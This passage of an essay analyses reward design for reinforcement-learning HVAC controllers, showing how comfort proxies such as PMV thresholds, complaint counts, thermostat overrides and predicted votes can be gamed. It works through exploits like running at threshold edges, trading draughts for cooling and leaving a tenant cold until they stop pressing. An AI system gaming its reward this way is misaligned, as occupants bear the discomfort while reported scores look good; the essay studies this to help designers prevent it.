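The main alternative to PMV is the adaptive model, which researchers derived from field studies. It is based on the observation that people adapt to their surroundings by opening windows, changing clothes and getting used to the season. According to the review *Progress in thermal comfort research over the last twenty years*, the field has moved away from Fanger's physical approach and now widely accepts the adaptive one.

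In Standard 55 the adaptive model is a straight line:

$$T_{\text{comfort}} = 17.8 + 0.31\,T_{\text{out}}$$

$T_{\text{out}}$ is an average of recent outdoor temperatures in °C. Under the standard, an indoor temperature within 3.5 °C of the line should be acceptable to 80 percent of people. When $T_{\text{out}}$ is 25 °C, the acceptable range is about 22 °C to 29 °C. At 29 °C, the typist in summer clothes would have a PMV of +1.3, which gives a predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) of about 40 percent.

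The two models disagree most about buildings without air conditioning. The review *Intelligent Building Control Systems for Thermal Comfort and Energy-Efficiency* (2021) reports that PMV overestimates how warm people feel in such buildings in summer, particularly in hot climates. It attributes this partly to poor estimates of clothing and activity and partly to adaptation. Data from Cheung and colleagues weakly support a difference between building types. Group averages followed PMV more closely in air-conditioned buildings (a slope of 0.53) than in naturally ventilated ones (0.37), but the share of correct predictions was almost the same, at 35 and 34 percent. Du and colleagues tried three revisions of PMV that allow for adaptation, and none improved its accuracy by more than 5 percent, so adaptation accounts for only part of PMV's error.

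The adaptive model would be too lenient as a reward in a building it wasn't meant for. Its limits apply where people can open windows and dress as they like, and the standard restricts it to spaces without mechanical cooling. The formula implies that if a designer used the model for a sealed office with a dress code, the controller could let the office reach 29 °C without a penalty, even though the occupants couldn't adapt in the ways that justify the limit.

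### Clothing and activity that nobody measures

Clothing is a key input to PMV and one of the hardest to estimate, as Rupp, Kazanci and Toftum (2021) note in *Investigating current trends in clothing insulation*. Most controllers use an assumed value, so the score doesn't change when occupants' actual clothing differs from it.

Suppose an office is at 21 °C in winter and the reward uses a clothing value of 1.0 clo. With the air speed, humidity and activity from the earlier example, the PMV is -0.12 and the PPD is about 5 percent. But some people work in trousers and a long-sleeved shirt, which van Paassen puts at 0.5 clo in *Fundamental Aspects of Thermal Comfort* (2004). Their PMV is -1.1, and the PPD for a group dressed like that is 31 percent.

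If the reward applies no penalty until the PMV falls below -0.5, the controller can save more energy by lowering the temperature to 19.2 °C. The PMV for the people in shirts is then -1.7, with a PPD of 61 percent, but the controller still gets a perfect comfort score.

Activity affects PMV nearly as much. Van Paassen lists typing at 1.2 met and sitting at 1.0. In the same office at 21 °C, the PMV of someone wearing the clothing assumed in the reward falls from -0.12 to -0.61 when they stop typing and read quietly.

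The errors can also go in the other direction. If everyone wears a thick sweater but the reward assumes a shirt, the controller will overheat the office and waste energy. A wrong assumption is initially a measurement error, and it becomes a loophole when the controller operates at the edge of a penalty-free range.

A controller can also exploit assumptions about seasonal clothing. Zaregarizi and Yavari assume that occupants switch from summer to winter clothing on the first of October. In an ordinary room, this would lower the neutral temperature overnight from 24.7 °C to about 21.6 °C, so a controller could cut heating that day even if nobody had changed clothes. The reverse switch in June would let it cut cooling. Both savings would come from changing the clothing value in the formula, and changing it gradually would remove most of the problem.

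A designer can also measure some of these inputs. In *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave their controller the number of people sitting, standing and walking in each zone of a simulated seven-zone office. The simulator is based on a real office in Hebei, China, where ceiling cameras count the occupants. The controller learned to increase cooling shortly before people got up and walked around. Clothing stayed fixed at 0.63 clo.

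Measuring clothing instead of assuming it would correct the error but give the controller a new way to raise its score. It could let an office cool until people put on coats, which would bring the PMV back towards zero without any extra heating. Whether this counts as gaming depends on what people have to wear. Wearing a sweater in winter is little trouble and saves a good deal of heating, and many would call it common sense. Someone typing in a winter coat is putting up with a cold room, but PMV accounts only for how much insulation the coat provides, not for whether the person wanted to wear it.

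### Humidity and air speed in place of temperature

A controller can often change the humidity and air speed, though not what people wear. Humidity and air speed both affect PMV, so the controller can trade them against temperature.

Humidity has a small effect on PMV. In the winter office at 21 °C, raising the relative humidity from 30 to 80 percent increases PMV by 0.28, as much as warming the room by 1.3 °C. A controller that runs the ventilation can raise humidity without a humidifier by closing the outdoor-air damper, which keeps in the moisture that people breathe out and saves the energy needed to heat fresh air. Van Paassen recommends a relative humidity of 30 to 70 percent and warns that the risk of mould rises steeply above that. PMV has no term for mould or stale air, so the formula implies that closing the damper can improve the comfort score while making the room worse.

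Air speed has a larger effect, and a controller has learned to use it. In Taipei, Yao, Huang and Teo (2025) let a simulated controller choose the temperature and flow rate of the supply air (*HVAC control based on reinforcement learning and fuzzy reasoning*). They used the flow rate to calculate the air speed for PMV. The controller learned to reach the same PMV with less cooling by blowing air faster. It saved 6.16 percent more in energy costs than learned controllers that chose only the supply temperature, and its comfort, as measured by PMV, was 15.15 percent better.

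Raising the air speed when occupants are too warm could be a real improvement. Van Paassen recommends keeping indoor air below 0.15 metres per second in the cold season but allows up to 0.5 in the hot season. Someone who is too warm will usually welcome a breeze, and a fan uses much less electricity than extra cooling.

But moving air can also be a draught, which ISO defines as unwanted local cooling of the body. PMV covers the body as a whole. Its accepted range of air speeds goes up to 1 metre per second, and ISO notes that people doing light, mostly seated work can feel speeds within that range as a draught. The standard has a separate formula for the percentage of people whom a draught bothers:

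$$\text{DR} = (34 - t_a)\,(v - 0.05)^{0.62}\,(0.37\,v\,\text{Tu} + 3.14)$$

Here $t_a$ is the air temperature, $v$ the air speed and $\text{Tu}$ the turbulence in percent, for which ISO suggests 40 when nobody has measured it. With this formula it is possible to work out what the trade costs. The typist in summer clothes is neutral in either of these rooms:

| | Still room | Breezy room |
|---|---|---|
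| Temperature | 24.7 °C | 26 °C |
| Air speed | 0.1 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| PMV | 0 | 0 |
| PPD | 5% | 5% |
| Bothered by draught | 7% | 26% |

A controller rewarded on PMV would choose the warmer, breezy room whenever the fan used less energy than the extra cooling a still room would need. When it is 32 °C outside, the warmer room takes in about 18 percent less heat through its walls and windows. The reward would be higher, but the share of people bothered by a draught would nearly quadruple. Yao and colleagues' simulation shows that a controller can learn to use air movement in place of cooling. The increase in draught discomfort is calculated from the formula, because the simulated room had no occupants.

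The draught formula predicts discomfort from draughts at the neck and can overestimate it at the arms and feet. According to ISO, people who feel warmer than neutral are also less sensitive to draughts, so the breeze is probably a benefit in a room at 28 °C. Near neutral, it is more likely to cause unrecorded discomfort, especially for someone under a vent who can't turn it down.

The PMV in Standard 55 permits higher temperatures than ISO's when air is moving, so a controller rewarded on it gets more reward from fast air. Tartarini and Schiavon found that this version is also the more biased of the two at relative air speeds of 0.2 metres per second and above, which are the conditions the controller would create.

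Fixing the air speed in the formula prevents the trade but makes the reward ignore draughts. Yang and colleagues' controller sets the fan in each zone to off, low, medium or high, while its reward assumes 0.15 metres per second throughout. A breeze therefore doesn't raise the reward directly. But when the controller runs a fan on high to cool a room quickly, people near the fan may feel colder than their recorded PMV indicates, and the draught doesn't lower the reward.

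A better solution is to keep air speed in PMV and subtract a penalty for predicted draught. The two rooms in the example above would then score differently. However, the draught formula requires the air speed near people's necks, which is seldom measured in buildings. A cap on air speed that varies by season would be cruder but easier to apply. ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), the current edition, still treats whole-body comfort and draught in separate chapters, so a designer who takes only PMV from the standard leaves out its assessment of draught.

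### Everything below 20 percent is free

Some designers penalize PMV or PPD only beyond a threshold. This creates a comfort band, and controllers run at its edge, as they do with temperature bands.

Gao, Li and Wen (2019), in *Energy-Efficient Thermal Comfort Control in Smart Buildings via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for a simulated laboratory in Singapore with 30 occupants. A neural network predicted the occupants' vote from temperature and humidity, with default values for everything else. The reward had no comfort penalty as long as the predicted vote stayed within a threshold on either side of zero. When the researchers varied the threshold, the votes clustered closely around each value they chose, and the cooling load fell as the threshold rose. They correctly present this as precise control, but it is also edge-running, because the controller kept the simulated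 occupants as warm as the reward allowed.

On test data, the network's typical error was about 1.1 points on the scale, more than twice the 0.5 threshold used in the comparison with other algorithms. If a controller holds the predicted vote at +0.5, some people in the room could easily feel neutral while others feel warm.

Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, used a much wider threshold. Their reward for a simulated five-zone building was

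$$r_t = -\,0.5 \times 0.0001\,P_t \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.1\;\text{PPD}_t \quad\text{(second term only if occupied and PPD}_t > 20)$$

where $P_t$ is the electrical power in watts. They chose 20 percent as the comfort limit in ASHRAE's guidelines and cite the 2017 edition of Standard 55, although Cheung and colleagues report that this edition had dropped PPD because it matched real dissatisfaction so poorly.

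A PPD of 20 percent corresponds to a PMV of −0.84 or +0.84. With the air speed, humidity and activity used above, someone in winter clothing reaches the lower limit at 17.7 °C, and someone in summer clothing reaches the upper limit at 27.5 °C. The comfort penalty is zero anywhere between neutral and these temperatures. A controller that kept the building at 18 °C all winter would therefore have the same comfort score as one that kept everyone at exactly neutral, and a much smaller energy penalty.

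Just past the threshold, the penalty jumps from zero to one point an hour, as much as the reward subtracts for 20,000 watts. This should discourage the controller from crossing the threshold. The penalty also keeps growing as PPD rises further, which avoids the problem with simple counts. But there is no penalty below the threshold, where many occupants may still be uncomfortable. In the field data that Tartarini and Schiavon analysed, 68 percent of people who felt slightly warm wanted to be cooler, and 54 percent of those who felt slightly cool wanted to be warmer. PPD counts all of them as satisfied, and the threshold leaves another fifth of the occupants out of the score.

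Jang and colleagues report that their method led to 15 percent fewer days with comfort violations than ordinary reinforcement learning, including in extreme weather. A violation was again a PPD above 20 percent. The improvement on the worst days may well be real, but this measure doesn't distinguish neutral days from days just under the limit.

A threshold seems reasonable because PMV is too inaccurate for small differences to mean much, and a controller that responds to them wastes energy. A limit of 0.5 would fit Tartarini and Schiavon's advice and lower the predicted share of dissatisfied people allowed without penalty from 20 to 10 percent.

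### A comfort score made of weather

Zaregarizi and Yavari's reward has the opposite weakness, since nothing their controller does can affect its comfort term. They set out to show that a comfort term based on PMV trains better controllers than an improvised one, using five simulated homes in CityLearn. Their reward, PIRS, is

$$r_t = 0.6\,r_{\text{energy}} + 0.2\left(1 - \frac{|\text{PMV}_t|}{3}\right) + 0.2\,r_{\text{grid}}$$

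The energy term rewards low electricity use, and the grid term penalizes use when electricity is expensive or, if prices are unavailable, carbon-intensive. The PMV uses the outdoor temperature, constant values for air speed and activity, and a clothing value that depends only on the month.

The comfort term is therefore a function of the weather and the calendar. Write $c_k$ for its value at step $k$. The total that the controller maximizes then splits into two parts:

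$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k \big(0.6\,r_{\text{energy},k} + 0.2\,r_{\text{grid},k}\big)\Big] + 0.2\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k c_k\Big]$$

The second part, the comfort term, does not depend on the policy $\pi$. It adds the same number to every policy's score, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, even if its weight is raised from 0.2 to 200. This means a controller can't game it, and it does nothing to protect occupants' comfort.

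Zaregarizi and Yavari argue that their comparison remains valid because they used the outdoor temperature in the same way for every learned controller. That makes the problem worse, because the comfort terms in the rival rewards are then also made of weather. What remains of the four rewards is their weights on energy and the grid:

| Reward | Energy weight | Grid weight | Comfort term | Cost | Ramping |
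|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.6 | 0.2 | Distance from a setpoint range | 1.11 | 1.55 |
| PIRS | 0.6 | 0.2 | PMV | 1.15 | 1.78 |
| Energy only | 1.0 | 0 | None | 1.35 | 2.36 |
| Naive comfort | 0.7 | 0.1 | Distance from 21 °C | 1.40 | 2.47 |

Cost and ramping (how sharply electricity demand changes from hour to hour) are relative to the rule-based controller, and lower is better. Zaregarizi and Yavari conclude that grounding the reward in the physics of comfort produces controllers that put less strain on the grid. But the manual reward doesn't use PMV, and it did better than PIRS on all five measures they report. The two rewards that did well have the largest grid weights, which is a simpler explanation for the smoother load.

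The grid weight probably explains only part of the results. Naive comfort has some grid weight, so it should have done better than energy only. It did slightly worse, though by little more than the variation between training runs. PIRS and the manual reward have the same optimal policy, but their ramping differed by about three times that variation, probably because of training. The learning algorithm has to estimate the total future reward, and a comfort term that varies with the weather changes that total. After only 50,000 steps, such effects can still be large. The comparison may therefore be some evidence of which irrelevant signals disturb learning least, but it can't show which definition of comfort is better for people.

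None of the five reported measures is about comfort. The paper does plot the comfort term over the year, but the term depends only on weather and the calendar, so the plot would look the same however the air conditioners in the five homes ran. The paper's observation that the term stays close to neutral for much of the time therefore describes the local climate.

A designer can catch this kind of fault before training by simulating the same weather twice, once with the equipment off and once at full power. If the comfort totals are equal, the term doesn't depend on what the controller does. Zaregarizi and Yavari suggest repeating their experiment in a simulator that provides indoor temperatures, which would make it a real test of PMV as a reward.

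## Complaints, thermostat overrides and comfort votes

A designer who doesn't trust PMV to predict how people feel can use occupants' complaints, thermostat overrides or votes instead. An unsolicited complaint is a call or message from an occupant who wasn't asked for feedback. A thermostat override is a manual change to a setting that the controller chose. A vote is an answer to a question in an app or survey, such as whether the person wants the room warmer, cooler or the same. None of these signals requires a guess about clothing or air speed, because both already affect how the person feels.

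The controller receives a signal only if an occupant takes the trouble to send one. If each complaint or override lowers the reward, the reward rises just as much when people stop complaining or adjusting the thermostat because they have given up as when they stop because they are comfortable.

### From feeling cold to leaving a record

Goins and Moezzi (2012), in *Links between occupant complaint handling and building performance*, list several reasons why occupants keep quiet. They may see no benefit in complaining, think they aren't allowed to, not know whom to tell, or expect it to take too much effort or cost them goodwill. Overrides and votes lose people at similar points:

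| Step | Who drops out: complaints | Who drops out: overrides | Who drops out: votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to act | People who fetch a sweater or change desks | People who do the same | People too busy to answer |
| Finding the channel | People who don't know whom to call | People with a locked thermostat or none | People without the app |
| Using it | People who expect no result | People who don't want to annoy colleagues | People tired of the question |
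| Leaving a record | People who grumble to a manager, or whose problem has no code in the log | People who bring a fan instead | People whose discomfort starts after the question |

Federspiel, in *Statistical Analysis of Unsolicited Thermal Sensation Complaints in Commercial Buildings* (1998), analysed two complaint logs covering 690 buildings and 23,500 people. One log, from a site in Texas, had codes for heat, cold, humidity and air movement but none for air quality, so it kept no usable record of complaints about stale air.

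About 7,500 people worked at the Texas site, and in a year they made 2,323 complaints about heat or cold, or 0.31 per person. The other log, from the Midwest, has 1,622 such complaints from about 16,000 people in just under four months, which is nearly the same yearly rate. *Using text analysis to listen to building users* (Moezzi and Goins, 2010) examined a survey database of 46,513 people, 42 percent of whom were dissatisfied with the temperature at work. The survey covered different buildings, so these figures don't show what share of dissatisfied people complain. Still, the gap is wide enough that most dissatisfied people probably complain rarely or never.

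Comfort votes come in more often, but with large gaps. In *A Field Study of Office Thermal Comfort Using Questionnaire Software*, Newsham and Tiller put five questions on office workers' screens twice a day for three months, and the workers answered 29 percent of the time.

In many offices the occupants can't override the temperature setpoint. Gunay, Shen and colleagues studied four large office buildings in *Modelling and analysis of unsolicited temperature setpoint change requests in office buildings*, and in three of them the setpoint changed only after someone complained. Where there is a thermostat, its settings may reflect the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Goins and Moezzi surveyed two well-liked American office buildings, and among the occupants dissatisfied with the temperature, more than a fifth in each building said they couldn't get at the thermostat. The share who said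 that other people adjusted it was 58 percent in one building and 36 percent in the other.

### Federspiel's model of hot and cold complaints

Complaints are rare but informative. In the Texas log, the average temperature was 26.6 °C when people complained of heat and 18.7 °C when they complained of cold. Federspiel calculated that holding every room between 21.1 °C and 23.9 °C would have prevented about 96.5 percent of the complaints. He concluded that most came from faults and poor control, and few from differences in preference. If that holds generally, a controller that reduces complaints by fixing their causes is working as intended.

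It may not hold everywhere. *Analyzing and modeling thermal complaints in a commercial building in France* (2021) points out that occupants may complain even in a building run according to the standards if the conditions don't match their needs. Most of the Texas temperatures also came from the callers, who read them off a thermostat and may have exaggerated.

Two years later, Federspiel's *Predicting the frequency and cost of hot and cold complaints in buildings* (2000) turned the idea into a mathematical model. In this account, people complain once they are hot or cold enough and have run out of ways to cope. Each person's threshold varies with clothing, activity and many other factors, and the room temperature varies too. A hot complaint occurs when the temperature rises above the threshold.

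The mathematics comes from level-crossing theory, which gives the average rate at which a fluctuating quantity crosses a limit. If temperature and threshold vary independently and both follow a normal distribution, the standard result is

$$\nu_h = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,\frac{s'}{s}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_H-\mu_T)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

Here $\nu_h$ is the rate of hot complaints, $\mu_T$ the average room temperature and $\mu_H$ the average threshold. $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap between threshold and temperature, and $s'$ is the standard deviation of its rate of change. Cold complaints follow the same formula with a lower threshold.

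Suppose a room averages 24 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 K, and a person's hot threshold averages 32 °C with a standard deviation of 2 K, so that $s$ is 2.5 K. Several things follow:

- Warming the room by 1 K multiplies hot complaints by 3.3.
- Halving the room's fluctuations cuts them by about 85 percent, if the fraction in front of the exponential stays the same.
- The average temperature at the moment of a complaint is 26.9 °C, far below the average threshold of 32 °C.

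The last result is close to the 26.6 °C in the Texas log, though the numbers in the example are only illustrative. It means that people who call at 27 °C do so on days when their threshold happens to be low. On most days they would sit in the same heat without calling. In this kind of model, a lack of calls shows only that people haven't reached their threshold for phoning, and they can be very uncomfortable before they reach it.

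A controller can sensibly minimize complaints by keeping the temperature steady, at the level where one more degree would add as many hot complaints as it removed cold ones. However, the formula counts threshold crossings, so an afternoon above the threshold counts as one complaint, the same as ten minutes. It is also symmetrical around the threshold. A room averaging 40 °C would have the same rate of hot complaints as one averaging 24 °C, because its temperature would rarely drop below the threshold and so could rarely rise past it again. This exploit is derived from the formula, and any engineer would spot it. The full model also treats complaints on arrival separately, which should catch a building that is already far too hot when people arrive in the morning. A controller trained on the crossing rate alone would lack that protection.

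### What a complaint costs the owner

Federspiel built the model partly to weigh the energy saved by uncomfortable conditions against the cost of the service calls they cause, so the cost of discomfort in this comparison is the cost of a technician's visit.

That price is low by his earlier figures. He estimated that better automation would have prevented 1,644 complaints in Texas and saved 2,980 hours of labour at 35 dollars an hour, or about 63 dollars per complaint. At 0.31 complaints per person, hot and cold complaints cost the site roughly 20 dollars per occupant per year in 1990s money. An owner who counted only this cost would not spend more than that to keep an occupant comfortable.

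Wang, Federspiel and Arens (2005) compared complaint rates with satisfaction ratings and presented the relationship as validating a method of costing discomfort. But even if complaints follow dissatisfaction closely, the cost of a call-out measures the technician's time and leaves out the discomfort of the people in a warm office, which is probably a much larger cost.

### When the count falls because people give up

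*Recalibration of the complaint prediction model* (2004) tested Federspiel's model on six buildings in three places. The original version predicted complaints poorly. After recalibration, the correlation between predicted and observed complaints was 0.49, so the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

In one comparison, the average temperature rose by 3 °F (1.7 K). The model predicted 5.3 times as many hot complaints, but the log showed only 2.4 times as many. The study attributes the difference to underreporting, which the building's chief engineer had noticed. If so, more than half of the expected complaints went unreported when the rooms got warmer. The model was only modestly accurate, however, so it may instead have overestimated the effect of the heat. No learning controller was involved, so this is measurement error in a real building, not gaming. But a controller penalized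 for logged complaints would have received less than half the intended penalty for the warmer rooms.

Complaints also seem to underreport cold more than heat. Federspiel suggested that people can cope with cold more easily, by dressing more warmly or moving about. In the recalibrated model, hot complaints rise faster with warming than cold complaints do with cooling, and the temperature with the fewest complaints is lower than in the original model. A controller that minimized complaints would therefore tend to run a building cool, using extra energy in summer. This is an inference from the model, but it fits a familiar pattern. In the survey database that Goins and Moezzi used, 56 percent of the people dissatisfied with the temperature said they were sometimes too cold in hot weather, though overcooling has other causes as well.

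Building managers also have ways to lower the number of complaints. Goins and Moezzi describe operators who make a complaint go away by telling the occupant that the problem doesn't exist or that nobody can fix it. They also found that fear of complaints can lead operators to run equipment long before people arrive and long after they leave. Either practice can reduce complaints while making the building worse. One occupant in Moezzi and Goins's database said of management, "Nothing I say would make any difference."

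The crudest way to try to reduce complaints without changing the temperature is to install a thermostat connected to nothing. Stories about these dummy thermostats have circulated in the building trade for decades. The idea is that people who can turn a dial will stop phoning to complain. Building operators reportedly use this exploit, but the evidence is weak because the anecdotes lack temperature records and complaint counts from before and after. They also don't establish how common the dummies are or how long any effect lasts.

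A vote can fail in the same way. Take an office of 100 people, 20 of them uncomfortable, where everybody answers 29 percent of the time. About 20 percent of the votes will then report discomfort. If the uncomfortable people lose faith and answer half as often, the share drops to 11 percent with no change in the room. Averaging more votes doesn't help, since the missing ones come from the people with most to report. (The bias could also run the other way at first, because annoyed people may be keener to answer.)

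### Whether having control is a benefit in itself

Dummy thermostats are hard to judge because feeling in control may itself do people some good. Moezzi and Goins write that satisfaction can come from the psychological value of control as well as from physical changes. If someone turns a disconnected dial and feels better, a lower complaint count reflects a real improvement, made at little cost to the owner.

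The benefit of a fake thermostat depends on occupants believing that it works, and one colleague with a thermometer can show that it doesn't. Moezzi and Goins argue that when managers ignore fixable problems or block people's attempts to adapt, employees take it as a sign of how little they matter. Discovering that the thermostat was fake would presumably be a very clear sign. Occupants who turn the dial instead of complaining also give technicians no reason to look for a stuck valve, so everyone else in the zone stays uncomfortable too.

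A working thermostat gives a feeling of control without either problem, at least to someone who doesn't share it. Moezzi and Goins caution that providing many controls isn't necessarily effective, and that constantly having to adapt can be stressful.

If occupants value being able to control the temperature, an override isn't necessarily a failure. A reward that subtracts a point for every override applies the same penalty whether the person was freezing or comfortable. It also subtracts nothing when the thermostat is locked, however uncomfortable people are. A fairer reward would penalize only the discomfort that led to an override, which the system could perhaps identify by asking people why they changed the setting.

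### Rewarding a controller for silence

*Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* describes a controller with a reward of this general kind. Every fifteen minutes it switches the heating or cooling on or off, and a simulated occupant who prefers 22 °C may override it. The probability of an override grows with the square of the distance from 22 °C, up to a cap. It is about 11 percent per step at 1 K and 25 percent at 1.5 K. In simulations the controller cost less to run than rule-based control, and the paper reports that comfort stayed the same or improved.

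The discomfort penalty applies only in a step with an override, and it depends on how recently the occupant made earlier ones:

$$C_t = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \left(e - e^{\,i/16}\right)|f_{t-i}|$$

The term $f_{t-i}$ is 1 or −1 if the occupant overrode the controller $i$ steps ago, and zero otherwise. An override fifteen minutes earlier adds 1.65 to the penalty, and one four hours earlier adds nothing. The sum starts at $i=1$, so it excludes the current override. In the formula as printed, an override after four hours without one therefore brings no penalty, and the controller loses only the small bonus it receives for each occupied step without an override.

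Under this formula, a controller could let a room cool until the occupant asks for heat, keep it warm for four hours, and then let it cool again. The occupant would have to ask several times a day, but the discomfort penalty would stay at zero. There is a case for forgiving a single override, since people sometimes press a button for no good reason, and a few presses a day may be a fair exchange for a lower bill. But someone who has to request heating every four hours is unlikely to consider the controller attentive. Starting the sum at $i=0$ would penalize every override.

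The simulated occupant also never gives up on the thermostat. Its chance of pressing depends only on the temperature and on whether the equipment is doing what it should, so the controller can't learn to discourage it. Real people learn to stop pressing when it doesn't help. Suppose a flat needs one unit of energy a day to keep its tenant warm, and the reward subtracts one point for each unit of energy and ten for each press of the thermostat. If the controller leaves the flat cold, the tenant presses once on the first day and then 20 percent less often each day, because pressing brings no heat. The presses subtract at most 50 points in total, however many years the tenant stays, while heating the flat would subtract one point every day.

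A controller is unlikely to plan to ignore the tenant. With a discount factor of 0.99 per fifteen-minute step, the presses in the first few days far outweigh anything it could save later. Ignoring the tenant would bring a net benefit only if the controller planned more than six weeks ahead.

The controller could still get there by accident. From the twelfth day, the expected penalty for presses is less than one unit a day, so even a controller that considered only the current day would get more reward by leaving the heating off. Learning controllers perform badly early in training, and boilers break down. In either case, a tenant could learn within a fortnight that the thermostat is useless, and the reward would then favor keeping the flat cold. This result also comes from the formula, with invented numbers. A minimum temperature that applies whether or not anyone presses would prevent the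 worst of the cold.

### A simulated home and a restless occupant

In *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*, Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021) simulated a smart home and its occupant, both reinforcement learners, to find out whether the home might exploit people's habits to raise its own reward. The home lost one point each time the person changed the temperature or humidity. The person chose among resting, watching television and exercising. They earned rewards for staying with an activity and lost some when their predicted mean vote (PMV) was outside a comfortable range.

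Suman and colleagues tried four versions of this person, which they called A to D, with and without the smart home:

| Person | Steps spent adjusting, without the home | With it | Person's own reward, without the home | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 11 | 253 | 260 |
| B | 13 | 8 | 255 | 256 |
| C | 26 | 36 | 264 | 197 |
| D | 22 | 26 | 255 | 201 |

The home helped A and B. C spent more time adjusting the settings and kept abandoning activities halfway through. C and D both had a narrower comfort range and an extra reward for leaving an uncomfortable room, so a wrongly set temperature made walking out more attractive. (The paper's text describes D's adjusting time as falling, but its table of results shows a rise.)

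C's body produces the most heat at rest and the least during exercise, the reverse of a real person's, so it isn't surprising that a home trained on ordinary people worked poorly for C. D's body is normal, yet its reward also fell by a fifth. D is therefore the more worrying result, although nobody knows how many real people resemble it.

The home was penalized for each adjustment, and C and D made more of them, so it did worse on its proxy as well as worse for the person. This was therefore not gaming. The harm in this simulation came from training the home on one kind of occupant and giving it another. But the experiment shows that a controller can change how its occupants behave, which is what an override count measures. Here they became restless, but different rewards might have made them passive, which would have improved the home's score.

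Suman and colleagues also put two people in the home and concluded that the controller became biased toward the one who changed the settings more. Their results give little support for this, because the more active person's adjusting time fell from 11 steps to 5 and the other's from 6 to 3, about half in each case. The concern is still reasonable because it follows from the formula. If one person in an office of ten presses five times a day and the others never touch the thermostat, a controller that minimizes presses will set the temperature for that one person.

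### Optimizing a prediction of one person's votes

Real complaints and presses are too scarce to train a controller on. At the Texas rate, a zone with ten people would produce about three complaints a year, while a controller acting every fifteen minutes would make about 35,000 decisions. One solution is a personal comfort model, which learns from a person's past votes and can then predict their vote at every step.

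In August 2026, Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, used such models as a reward. They trained what they call a comfort oracle for each of 14 people, using heart rate, skin temperature, the temperature near the body and the weather. The oracle gives the probability that the person wants the surroundings cooler, warmer or unchanged. At each step a controller chose a change of up to five degrees in either direction and earned

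$$R_t = w_c\,p_{t+1} - w_a\,|a_t| - w_s\,[a_t \ne a_{t-1}] - w_e\,E_t$$

where $p_{t+1}$ is the oracle's probability of "no change" after the action $a_t$. The other terms penalize large actions, switching between actions and a stand-in for energy use. There was no building, real or simulated in detail. The controller adjusted a number that represented temperature, and the oracle judged the result.

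Ihianle and colleagues used the same oracle for both the reward and the comfort score they report. A controller that exploited a flaw in the oracle would therefore get a better comfort score.

Some of the oracles were flawed. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, no oracle scored above 0.38, and several scored zero or below. The oracle for participant 8 was right 89 percent of the time but had a kappa of exactly zero. A program that always answered "no change" would get the same scores, and it would give a controller no way to detect when the person is cold.

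Ihianle and colleagues also checked how well the controllers' actions matched the votes people had really cast. With weather data from the previous hour, the results were:

| Controller | Comfort according to the oracle | Reward | Agreement with real votes (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit | 0.700 | 89.9 | 0.04 |
| Q-learning | 0.668 | 84.4 | −0.01 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.678 | 84.4 | 0.13 |

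The contextual bandit, which considers only the next step, earned the most reward but matched people's votes less well than the deep Q-network. Q-learning earned the same reward as the deep Q-network but agreed with the votes no better than chance. It did so by leaving the temperature alone 98 percent of the time, which is usually right but doesn't help anyone who is uncomfortable. All three kappas are low and the sample is small, so these results are weak evidence about which controller is best, but better evidence that the reward doesn't track what people asked for.

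The energy comparison is even less reliable. The paper reports an average change of 2.6 degrees for Q-learning, but the average can't have been more than about 0.1 degrees if Q-learning made a change in only 2 percent of steps and no change exceeded five degrees.

A controller with more freedom could exploit the oracles, which would be worse than matching the votes poorly. The oracles are collections of decision trees, and a decision tree gives the same answer everywhere beyond the edge of its data. Suppose someone's warmest recorded vote was "no change" at 27 °C. The oracle may then give much the same prediction at 32 °C, which would not stop a controller that saves energy by letting the room heat up from going past 27 °C. This exploit is inferred from how the models work. Limiting the controller to conditions in which the person has voted would prevent it, as long as new votes keep coming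 in.

### Preferences that adapt to what people get

New votes also pose a difficulty, because people's preferences depend partly on what they are used to. Moezzi and Goins suggest that building users base their expectations on what they think somebody can reasonably do, rather than on an ideal, so they forgive flaws in an old building that they would resent in a new one.

Suppose a controller retrains its comfort model every month on occupants' votes. Each month, the energy term in its reward lowers the winter temperature to 0.3 K below the level occupants last voted acceptable. They dress a little more warmly, get used to it and vote "no change" again. After ten months of heating, the office is 3 K colder, even though every monthly score was excellent, the votes were honest and the model predicted them correctly. This scenario is inferred from the reward, and whether it counts as gaming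 is open to dispute.

One argument for the controller is that people do adapt to temperature, which is the basis of the adaptive comfort model. People who have got used to 20 °C may be as comfortable as they once were at 23 °C, with a much smaller heating bill. But someone may vote "no change" either because they are comfortable or because they have stopped hoping for anything better, and the vote doesn't show which. Philosophers call preferences formed by this kind of resignation adaptive preferences, and many doubt that satisfying them does people much good.

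A simple test is to offer the choice again for one week by giving people an easy way to turn the heating up, at no cost to them and without bothering colleagues. If they leave it alone, they have probably adapted, but if half of them turn it up on Monday morning, the earlier votes reflected resignation. Newcomers' votes are also useful because newcomers haven't had months to lower their expectations. However, their bodies haven't had time to get used to the cold either, so their votes will make the office look somewhat worse than it is for everyone else.

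## What a comfort measure leaves out

Even honest votes about temperature don't measure air quality. The review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cites a survey of two Norwegian buildings in which poor air quality and lack of natural light each scored 9 out of 10 as influences on comfort, ahead of uncomfortable temperature at 8. Most rewards for building controllers cover only temperature and energy, so keeping the air fresh doesn't increase the reward, though the air may stay fresh anyway. A good average across rooms can also hide one very cold room.

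### When omitted goods compete with rewarded ones

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when a proxy that covers only part of what people want leads to harm. They describe each state of the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, such as warmth and fresh air. True welfare $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so at the limit, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value, $b_i$. The proxy rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others.

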